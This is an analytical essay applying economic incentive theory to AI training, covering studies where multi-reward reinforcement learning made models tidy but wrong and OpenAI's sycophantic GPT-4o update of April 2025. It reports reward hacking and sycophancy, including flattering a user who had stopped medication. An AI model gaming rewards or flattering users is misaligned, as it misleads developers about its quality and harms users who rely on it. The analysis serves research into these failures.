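Economists worked out much of this for human employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. Their first example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Standardised tests cover basic skills but leave out curiosity, creative thinking and much of speaking and writing. A bonus for test scores may make a teacher work harder, but it also draws her attention away from what the test omits.

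In their model, a worker divides attention among tasks until the pay for a little more attention to any of them equals its personal cost. Suppose a school can measure basic skills exactly and higher-order thinking not at all. The best bonus for an extra hour's worth of basic skills is then

*B*<sub>1</sub> − *s* × *B*<sub>2</sub>,

where *B*<sub>1</sub> is the benefit of another hour on basic skills, *B*<sub>2</sub> the benefit of another hour on thinking, and *s* the time that thinking loses when basic skills gain an hour. If the benefits are 6 and 10 and thinking loses half an hour, the best bonus is 1, although the hour itself is worth 6. If thinking loses 36 minutes, the best bonus is zero. The full formula also allows for noisy measurements and for workers who dislike risk, both of which bring a positive bonus down further.

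The sign of *s* matters for AI because a cheap signal does harm only to the extent that it draws effort away from something better. When work on one task makes another easier, *s* is negative and the best bonus exceeds 6. If training a model to pass software tests also made its code easier to read, a developer would have reason to reward passing the tests by more than it is worth on its own.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract. A homeowner can easily tell whether a builder finished on time, but not how much care he took. If the job is worthless without care, any bonus for speed is a mistake, because the builder would put all his attention into speed. The argument depends on the builder being willing to do some work without a bonus. The rough equivalent of that willingness in a language model is what it learned before reinforcement learning. If a developer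 gives a signal no weight in training, the behaviour it measures stays more or less as it was, and the developer can keep the signal as a held-out test.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, however, the employer sets the bonus knowing how the worker will respond, and can change it at will. A developer with the same knowledge would see the displacement coming and choose weights to prevent it. Harmful displacement can last in AI only if something stops the developer from correcting the weights. Perhaps nobody knows what the costly signal is worth, or somebody outside the company fixes the rate, just as English shopkeepers under the Tudors faced a rate backed by fines and prison.

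### When no weights will work

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) show in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that a high enough weight on B does not always bring B back, although it does in the model so far. In their example, a student's grade combines a test and homework. She can improve both by studying, or she can cheat on the test or copy the homework from the internet.

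Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both a student's test score and homework score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score alone. If the teacher counts only the test, the student will cheat, because an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of study adds 2. If the test and the homework each make up half the grade, an hour of study still adds 2 points, but an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. The student will study if the test's weight is between one third and two thirds, provided that scores rise in proportion to effort.

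Now suppose cheating and copying add 5 points each. Study is then the better choice only if neither piece of work counts for more than two fifths of the grade, which is impossible because the two pieces make up the whole grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that more complicated grading rules do not help either, as long as higher scores never lower the grade, because the student can always get the same scores by replacing an hour of study with less than an hour of dishonest work.

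This is closer to forgery than to a badly chosen mint ratio. The teacher cannot tell a point gained by study from one gained by cheating, so changing how much the test counts relative to the homework will not fix the problem. She needs a different test or a way to catch cheats. A developer has the same problem with the sorting program that merely stores the right outputs, because changing the weight on the tests does not help the developer tell a real solution from a fake.

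### An index of distortion

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI. Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluation without doing what the developer wanted. Their main result rests on four assumptions: the quality of an answer has several dimensions, such as accuracy and brevity; the evaluation captures only some of them; the AI model's behaviour responds to the evaluation; and its effort is limited.

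They also assume that a model's behaviour partly reflects the evaluation and partly the developer's true aims, which it has absorbed to some degree. The share due to the evaluation is λ, a number between 0 and 1. In the notation used above, a measured quality *i* has an effective weight of

λ*w*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1 − λ)*v*<sub>*i*</sub>,

and an unmeasured one has only (1 − λ)*v*<sub>*i*</sub>. Wang and Huang prove that, with diminishing returns, unmeasured qualities get less effort than the developer would want, and that the developer loses value as a result.

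They conclude that reward hacking is a structural feature of any finite evaluation rather than a bug that engineers can fix. The proof does not show that the loss is large. In an example with two equally valuable qualities and the square-root returns used earlier, the evaluation measures only one quality, at its true worth. If λ is 0.5, effort splits 80:20 and the developer loses about 5% of the possible value. If λ is 0.05, the loss is about 0.03%.

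Wang and Huang predict which qualities will suffer by dividing each quality's effective weight by its true value. The result, the distortion index *D*<sub>*i*</sub>, equals λ*w*<sub>*i*</sub>/*v*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1 − λ) for a measured quality and 1 − λ for an unmeasured one. They draw two conclusions about qualities that respond to effort in the same way, but neither holds as stated. The first is that a quality with a higher index gets more effort than one with a lower index. The second is that a measured quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1.

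The ranking holds only if all the qualities have the same true value, which the proof takes for granted. Effort follows the effective weight, which is the true value multiplied by the index. A quality worth 10 with an index of 0.9 has an effective weight of 9, and a quality worth 1 with an index of 1.5 has an effective weight of 1.5, so the first gets far more effort despite its lower index.

The claim about too much or too little effort fails even when the true values are equal. In the next table, each of three qualities is worth 1, λ is 0.5, returns grow with the square root of effort, and there are 100 units of effort to divide. The developer would want 33 units on each quality.

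| Quality | Reward weight | Index | Effort in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the user | 5 | 3 | 78 |
| Passing tests | 2 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Honesty | not measured | 0.5 | 2 |

Passing tests has an index well above 1 and still gets too little effort, because pleasing the user pays even better. Wang and Huang's own equations give the correct threshold. Let μ* be the gain in weighted reward from one more unit of effort in training, and μ<sup>best</sup> the gain in true value from one more unit when the developer's ideal split applies. If *g*′ is the extra quality that a little more effort produces, then

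*D*<sub>*i*</sub> *v*<sub>*i*</sub> *g*′(effort in training) = μ* and *v*<sub>*i*</sub> *g*′(ideal effort) = μ<sup>best</sup>.

Since *g*′ falls as effort rises, a quality gets too much effort exactly when *D*<sub>*i*</sub> exceeds μ*/μ<sup>best</sup>. In the table that ratio is 1.96, between the indices of 1.5 and 3.

The index remains useful at the extremes because, as long as every quality gets some effort, the one with the highest index gets too much and the one with the lowest gets too little. If accuracy and user satisfaction are the only qualities involved, this is enough for Wang and Huang's account of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. With more qualities, the outcome depends on how overvalued a signal is compared with the others. Similarly, a coin that the mint overvalues will still disappear if people can pay with one that it overvalues more.

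Wang and Huang say that a developer can compute the index before releasing a model, since software can calculate how a reward model responds to each quality. But the index also needs the true values, which they propose to get from experts or user studies, the costly signals at risk of displacement. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, avoids this difficulty by measuring only how well a set of test questions covers each quality. A quality that no question covers gets the maximum score of 1, so a high score is a warning of neglect, as a low score is in Wang and Huang's index. Because the library leaves out true values, it can detect a gap in coverage but not an overvalued signal.

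A fifth assumption concerns models that use software tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. If the evaluation budget does not keep up, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. Wang and Huang infer that reward hacking must become more severe without limit. That does not follow from a count of qualities alone, because many new interactions may hardly matter. The count does suggest why thorough evaluation could become more expensive as models gain tools, which would widen the cost gap a team faces.

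### Four questions for the cases

Real developers do not publish tables of *w*, *c* and *v*, but four questions can still help determine whether a case from AI development resembles Gresham's law.

1. **Who fixes the exchange rate between the signals, and what happens to someone who departs from it?** The rate may be a line of training code, a company's release rule or the formula behind a public ranking. If the people who lose by it can easily change it, the displacement should not last.

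2. **Do the signals differ in real worth?** If the cheap one is as good a guide as the costly one, replacing it is ordinary substitution. Answering this takes evidence from outside both signals, such as how the model performs in use.

3. **Did the costly signal lose use or influence?** Growth in cheap measurement is not enough, because a company can run a thousand more automatic tests and keep every one of its expert reviews. Nor is it enough that the reviews continue, if nobody acts on them.

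4. **Did optimisation change what the cheap signal means?** A worn shilling contains the same silver however many people choose to spend it. A test score can become a worse guide to quality because developers train on it, and in that case Goodhart's law may explain the damage better than Gresham's.

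## Training on several rewards with fixed weights

A developer who trains a model on several rewards at once must decide how much each counts, usually by setting numbers in the training code. These weights are the closest thing in AI development to a mint ratio. Under the displacement condition, a reward should lose influence if its weight is too low for the effort it takes to earn, as gold left America when the mint undervalued it. Several research groups have run training experiments that come close to testing this prediction, although they did not design them to test Gresham's law.

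Most of the experiments use mathematics problems with known answers, so accuracy is as easy to measure as neat formatting or brevity, though much harder to achieve. Any displacement here therefore comes from how easily the model learns to satisfy each reward, not from how hard each one is to measure.

### How several rewards become one update

Suppose an answer scores 1 or 0 for being correct, 1 or 0 for having the required format, and 1 or 0 for being short enough. The training code multiplies each score by its weight and adds them up:

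*R* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*r*<sub>3</sub>.

When correctness, format and length each have a weight of 1, a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long scores [1,0,0], for a total of 1. A wrong answer that is well formatted but too long scores [0,1,0], also for a total of 1. Training uses only the total, so it treats the two answers as equally good.

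Many developers turn totals into updates with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, and the code gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (*R* − average *R* in the group) / (standard deviation of *R* in the group).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. In one example group, all four answers are short enough.

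| Answer | Correct | Format | Length | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right but untidy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Wrong but tidy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Wrong and untidy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong and untidy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The wrong but tidy answer gets the same reward as the right one. If tidiness is easier to learn than mathematics, the model will learn it first.

A larger weight on accuracy would break this tie, but it wouldn't help with questions the model never gets right, because every answer scores 0 for accuracy. Format and length alone then determine the advantages. Reducing those two weights doesn't help either. If the developer cuts both to a tenth, the differences between totals shrink tenfold, but so does the standard deviation that GRPO divides them by, so the advantages stay the same.

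### Accuracy, format and length

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained two language models on 10,000 mathematics problems with these three rewards weighted equally. The required format was a block of reasoning followed by a block containing the answer, and nothing else. An answer earned the full reward for length up to 2,800 tokens and none at 3,000, where the program cut it off. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem.

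With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40 of training, while the average accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the total, which came from the format and length rewards, rose from 1.187 to 1.883. The model's answers became short and tidy, but most of them were wrong. The total still rose because the rewards had equal weights and the model gained about four points on the easy ones for every point of accuracy it lost.

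The loss was also hard to reverse, because GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that appear in a group. If all problems were equally difficult, about 9% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47% would contain none at 0.090. Both figures are higher in practice because real problems differ in difficulty.

Yuan and colleagues then tested the model on three sets of problems and compared it with a version trained with adaptive weights, which change during training. The table gives average scores over the three tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

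| Qwen3-4B | Before this training | Fixed equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.9 | 37.5 | 60.7 |
| Format | 25.6 | 94.4 | 70.2 |
| Length | 56.4 | 94.2 | 69.3 |
| "Overall" | 46.0 | 75.4 | 66.8 |

"Overall" is the paper's summary score, the plain average of the other three rows. The fixed-weight model scores higher on it than the adaptive one, and the original model scores lowest, although it solves far more problems than the fixed-weight model. A team that picked its release by this score would repeat the error that equal weights caused in training.

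Each of the three rewards measures what it is supposed to measure, unlike a reward based on users' thumbs-up, which may favour flattery. The developer wants correct answers, software needs the format to find them, and long answers take more computing time. Yuan and colleagues emphasise that adding up valid rewards can be enough to make a model worse.

This does not always happen. The second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, went from an average accuracy of 8.5 to 15.9 under the same fixed weights, and to 18.6 under adaptive ones. Its format score rose from 19.9 to 97.8 at the same time. It was a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and it had little accuracy to lose. Learning to mark its final answer clearly may also have helped it get credit for problems it could already solve. On the hardest of the three tests, however, its accuracy fell from 0.6 to zero under fixed weights.

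The training method also affects the result. Yuan and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that compares each answer with a learned prediction of its reward. With the same rewards and equal weights, average accuracy ended at 54.3, less than two points below where it started. The 18-point loss therefore came from the combination of equal weights and GRPO. A mint ratio is simpler because an ounce of silver settles the same debt however the payment is recorded.

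Giving accuracy twice the weight of each other reward, still under GRPO, raised the final accuracy from 37.5 to 45.9, still ten points below the original model. The model had gained four points on the easier rewards for each point of accuracy it lost, which suggests why doubling the weight was too little, although training would have gone differently under other weights.

The same pattern appeared, less consistently, when Yuan and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, with one reward for correctness and another for citations. On a set of questions that call for long explanations, training with equal weights raised Llama 3.1 8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. In one case from these experiments, the documents named the person the question asked about, Rob Davies. The model cited the right document and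 fluently described the Department of Trade and Industry, but didn't give his name.

Equal weights did almost no harm when the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from a single reward model. These scores tend to rise together, and adaptive weights improved their average by less than one point. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of tasks where work on one helps with the others.

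### Weights that change during training

Congress took more than forty years to change its first mint ratio, but a developer can change a reward weight partway through a training run, and software can change it at every step. Yuan and colleagues propose the following rule.

1. For each reward, keep a running average of the scores, their standard deviation and the latest change in the average. In the mathematics experiments, each update keeps nine-tenths of the old average and adds a tenth of the new batch's.

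2. Compute a shortfall factor, softplus(5 × (average of all rewards − average of this reward)). The function softplus(*x*) = ln(1 + e<sup>*x*</sup>) is close to zero when *x* is well below zero and close to *x* when *x* is large, so a reward that lags behind the others gets a high factor.

3. Compute a volatility factor, 1 + standard deviation / average. It is high when the model earns the reward on some answers and misses it on many others.

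4. Compute a progress factor, softplus(−5 × latest change), which is higher when a reward is stagnant or falling than when it is rising.

5. Multiply the three factors for each reward, then rescale the results so that the weights average 1.

At step 40, the Qwen model has an accuracy score of 0.09 and format and length scores of about 0.94 each. The shortfall factor is 2.89 for accuracy and 0.22 for each of the others. The volatility factor is about 4.2 for accuracy and about 1.25 for the others, and if nothing has changed recently, the progress factors are all equal. After rescaling, accuracy has a weight of 2.87, and format and length have 0.065 each. A right but untidy answer now receives a reward of 2.94, compared with 0.13 for a wrong but tidy one.

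The rule gives accuracy a lot of extra weight without any information about how much accuracy matters. It would do the same for any reward that lagged, including one the developer hardly cared about. Yuan and colleagues also let the developer supply a preference, but setting it to favour accuracy by two to one gave an average accuracy of 60.2, slightly below the 60.7 reached without a preference.

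The evidence that adaptive weights prevent the collapse is strong. On the largest test, which has 500 problems, the fixed-weight model solved 72 fewer than the original, and the adaptive model solved one more. The evidence that adaptive training improves on the original model is weaker. Nearly all of the gain from 55.9 to 60.7 comes from solving about nine more problems on the other two tests, which contain only 83 and 30 different problems. The 60.7 score also comes from a single training run with the best of the twelve settings that the paper reports. The average over the twelve is 57.7, and two ended below the original model.

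Adaptive rules can also fail. Two earlier ones, tested on the same Qwen model, ended with average accuracies below the starting point. The rule that raised the weight of whichever reward scored lowest ended at 43.5, and the rule that raised the weight of whichever reward had improved most ended at 51.2.

He and colleagues use a simpler rule. They divide each reward's standard deviation by its average and set the weights in proportion to these ratios. If half the answers are correct and 95% have the right format, the ratios are 1 and 0.23, so accuracy gets about 81% of the weight and format 19%. Once nearly every answer earns a reward, that reward no longer helps to tell good answers from bad, so its weight shrinks. In their tool-use experiment, where format was the slower reward to learn, the rule helped the model learn it faster.

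The gains were modest. Under GRPO, accuracy on a test of tool use rose from 32.6% to 33.5% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 36.3% to 36.4% for one with 3 billion. On a summarisation task, the average score rose from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20, as marked by the same model that had supplied the training rewards. The rule added less than 3% to the computing time, so even a small gain may be worth having.

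In *JudgePanel* (2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon trained a 14-billion-parameter model to compare two answers by writing out a discussion among several imaginary judges. Training used four rewards, for the verdict, the quality of the discussion, efficiency and format. The format reward stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the others kept changing throughout training. The researchers set a target for each reward and used a rule that raises the reward's weight quickly when the reward is below its target and lowers the weight slowly when it is above. Limits on each weight keep any one reward from taking over or disappearing.

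Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 89.5% on RewardBench, which measures agreement with known preferences between pairs of answers. Training with GRPO lowered the score to 87.5% with fixed weights and raised it to 90.0% with adaptive weights. On another benchmark, training with fixed weights barely changed the model's score. Unlike the other rules, the one Qian and colleagues use requires a person to judge what is good enough for each reward.

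### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Another remedy is to change what earns the easy reward. Liu and colleagues tested this after finding that neither different weights nor their new method, a variant of GRPO called GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), solved the problem.

GRPO adds up each answer's rewards and then compares the totals, while GDPO compares the answers on each reward separately and then adds up the advantages. GRPO's order discards information. In a group of two answers, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, so GRPO gives an answer that satisfies both rewards no more credit than one that satisfies only one, whereas GDPO gives it twice as much.

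GDPO also favours rare successes. Suppose accuracy and format are the only rewards, and of eight answers, one is right but untidy, four are wrong but tidy, and three are wrong and untidy. GRPO gives the right answer and the four tidy ones the same advantage, +0.77. GDPO gives the right answer +1.65 and each tidy one +0.62, because only one answer was correct while half were tidy. This may be why equal weights did less damage under GDPO when Yuan and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B. Average accuracy there ended at 52.5.

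However, the method did not make weights reliable. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that reasons at length, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, by no more than 1.3 percentage points under either method. The share clearly increased only at 0.25, a threshold like the one in the constant-returns example. A developer who halved the length weight and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that it did not matter.

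The length reward then went only to answers that were also correct. Under the old rule, a wrong short answer and a correct long one both scored 1 point. Under the new rule, the wrong short answer scores 0, the correct long one scores 1, and a correct short one scores 2.

| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
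| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO and the conditional reward, the model was more accurate than before training and exceeded the limit about a seventh as often. Lowering the weight on length now led to a steady rise in overlong answers, as expected. But the benefit was concentrated on AIME, where many problems need long reasoning. On four other tests, accuracy under GDPO changed by less than two points. Whether the original length reward did harm depends on the developer's aims. A company with high computing costs might accept a few more errors on competition problems in return for much shorter answers.

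*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar problem in a model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The model gained points for overlap with the correct answer and for relying on the documents it found, and lost points for using many searches, repeating a search and making malformed requests. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on separate test questions had fallen to 19.9%, from 26.8% at step 500.

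Verma argues that changing the weights in such a sum only moves the problem elsewhere, because the model can always collect some points without being right. That is too strong as a general claim, since doubling the weight on accuracy recovered eight points for Qwen3-4B. It does hold for questions the model never answers correctly, where no weight on correctness has any effect. Verma's solution is to multiply the other four parts by

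*F* / (1 + e<sup>−*F*</sup>),

where *F* is the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for one that is half right and 0.73 for a perfect one. Its smooth rise gives the model some credit for getting closer, which a strict rule based on right and wrong would not.

The book reports that this ended the problem, but its measurements are uncertain. Two evaluations of its best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and about 23.1%, and Verma had not found out why. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. The case of Rob Davies and the AIME results are better evidence that easy rewards can crowd out correctness when wrong answers can earn them.

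A conditional reward also works only if the model gets some answers right. If the model almost never succeeds, it almost never earns the other rewards and has little to learn from. In that case, Verma recommends starting with easier questions, partial credit or example solutions.

Easy rewards can do harm at the wrong weight, but removing them altogether is not a good alternative. When Verma kept only the reward for correctness, training collapsed around step 600, and the model made large numbers of useless searches. When Qian and colleagues dropped the format reward, agreement on RewardBench fell from 91.3% to 89.0%.

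### When a higher weight backfires

If a mint offers more for gold, people bring it more gold. The fixed-weight model similarly assumes that raising a reward's weight never reduces the quality being rewarded. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, found cases in which raising a weight did reduce that quality.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business procedures into flow charts. Software scored each chart from 0 to 1 on syntax (whether it followed the rules of the notation), readability, and similarity to a reference chart. One version of the reward weighted the three scores equally, and three others each gave one score three times the weight of either of the other two. The training method was related to GRPO and, like it, compares answers within a group.

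For Llama, tripling the relative weight on syntax reduced the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662. The notation has 16 rules, so the average number of violations per chart rose from about one to more than five. Extra weight on readability lowered the readability score from 0.934 to 0.813, and extra weight on matching the reference lowered the matching score from 0.594 to 0.564. In the last case, Llama produced a usable chart for only 38 of the 105 test descriptions, compared with 102 under equal weights.

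Rombach and colleagues suggest that when one quality dominates the total, the answers in a group may differ too little on that quality to guide training. They also point out that all three scores depend on the same chart, so a change that improves one score can easily lower another.

The paper's summary overstates the results when it says that equal weights consistently did better. For Qwen, extra weight on readability raised the readability score from 0.923 to 0.946 and brought the charts closer to the reference, but made syntax worse. Extra weight on syntax did not significantly change syntax. These models had all been trained on example charts before reinforcement learning. When Llama started reinforcement learning without that training, extra weight on matching the reference produced better scores on all three qualities than equal weights did.

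Chance probably explains part of this. The experiment included two mathematically identical versions of the equal-weight reward, programmed differently. Llama with prior practice scored 0.869 and 0.926 on syntax with them. Without practice, it scored 0.839 and 0.664, a difference of 0.175. The drop of 0.264 after tripling the weight on syntax is larger, but each weighting had only one run from each starting point, so the true effect of the change could be much smaller.

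## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), when one user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

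According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

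OpenAI twice weighed signals that were easy to collect against ones that took more work. During training, it added users' ratings to the rewards. Before the release, it had to decide whether to trust good test results or its expert testers' doubts.

### Thumbs-up as a reward

OpenAI's rewards cover several qualities, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost the company almost nothing to collect. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can also favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

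A new reward can have this effect even if the developer leaves the old weights alone. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the new one a weight of *w*, the flattering answer gets the higher total when

0.6 + 0.9*w* > 0.8 + 0.5*w*,

which means any *w* above 0.5. The primary reward still prefers the frank answer by the same margin, but training now favours flattery.

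Outsiders can't check whether this happened, because OpenAI's account omits the weights of the reward signals. OpenAI also calls its diagnosis an early assessment. Besides adding the ratings, the update changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An ablation, in which developers retrain a model with one change left out, could show how much the ratings contributed, but OpenAI didn't report one. Testing every combination of just these three changes would take eight versions of the model.

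Other accounts of the cause differ. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, which would be a cause outside training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) are more definite than the company. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. It is also unclear how new the reward was. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as something the company already used to teach its models.

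### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

OpenAI's account includes no controlled comparison, but Meta ran one on a similar signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from Meta's chatbot. Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get one, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and they differed only in the weight on hearts. Each reward applied only to its own set of prompts.

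| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The researchers kept the weight on helpfulness fixed, but helpfulness fell further as they raised the weight on hearts. The gain in hearts at the lower weight is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. At the higher weight, the interval is 19% to 37%.

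The goodbyes appeared because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request.

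Han and colleagues found that the chatbot's tone became more cheerful. Their results support part of OpenAI's diagnosis, that a modest weight on users' approval can weaken other rewards. But they did not measure sycophancy, so their results do not show whether approval favours agreement in particular.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the preference for agreement in three collections of human preferences. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction. In votes by real users on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%. In the remaining cases, more than half of the total, the two were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that deserved it.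 But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer grew from 8.6 to 23.4 percentage points. On such claims, paid annotators in five countries, whose preferences made up another collection, favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

So users do not always reward flattery, which fits OpenAI's cautious wording. Even a weak preference can matter once a model is trained on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained versions of a small model using automated judges, some instructed to favour qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony and others to favour their opposites. After ten steps, the models trained for these qualities agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts, and after a thousand steps, 2.95 points more often. The researchers had picked qualities likely to encourage sycophancy,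 so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary training.

Their work also bears on memory. OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model OpenAI withdrew. The users were invented, so the result shows only that memory could have contributed to the sycophancy in April 2025.

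### The decision to release

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of safety and of skills such as mathematics and coding. In-house experts also talked to each new model, which the company internally called a vibe check. Finally, OpenAI ran A/B tests on a small share of users and looked at ratings, preferences and usage.

The April update generally did well in automated tests, and A/B tests suggested that users liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. OpenAI says it considered holding back the update based only on the testers' comments, but released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

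The Times investigation describes a sharper disagreement. Engineers had made many versions of the update and chosen a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

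OpenAI, by contrast, says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. The difference matters because overlooking a vague complaint is easier to excuse than overlooking a correct diagnosis.

The A/B results were also weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings, which its A/B tests also measured. If the model had learned to earn a thumbs-up with flattery, it would tend to do well in the tests for the same reason. Meta's live test had this problem too. The version with the highest weight on hearts did best on hearts, and the researchers discovered its needless goodbyes by reading the answers.

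OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That might not have prevented the mistake, since HH also did well on daily return visits. At Meta, short-term approval and later use also rose together. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of answers that new users gave a heart on their first day, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. A count of visits does not show whether people return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it flatters them.

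### Why the testers counted for less

Testers could raise their unease for discussion, but OpenAI's rules gave them no power to stop a release. Some safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for false statements and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a release.

A sycophancy test could have expressed that unease as a number to compare with the A/B results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had already developed such a test in 2022. Commercial pressure may also have mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI, and HH did well on it.

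The comparison with money is loose, and neither OpenAI nor the Times makes it. Tudor currency laws penalised people for paying a premium for good coins, but OpenAI's managers faced no such penalty for giving the testers' judgement extra weight. They discussed doing so and decided against it. Good and bad shillings also passed at the same value, whereas the users' approval counted for more than the testers' doubts. OpenAI's rules resembled a ban on premiums only in that they gave the testers no formal way to make a strong objection count for more than a mild one.

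A better parallel is coins that a shopkeeper cannot tell apart. A thumbs-up for a correct answer and a thumbs-up for a compliment count equally in the total, even though the compliment is worth less to the user and probably easier for a model to produce. OpenAI said its A/B tests lacked the signals to show in enough detail how sycophantic the model was. The company could have refused to act on the ratings, but it didn't know how much of the approval was for flattery.

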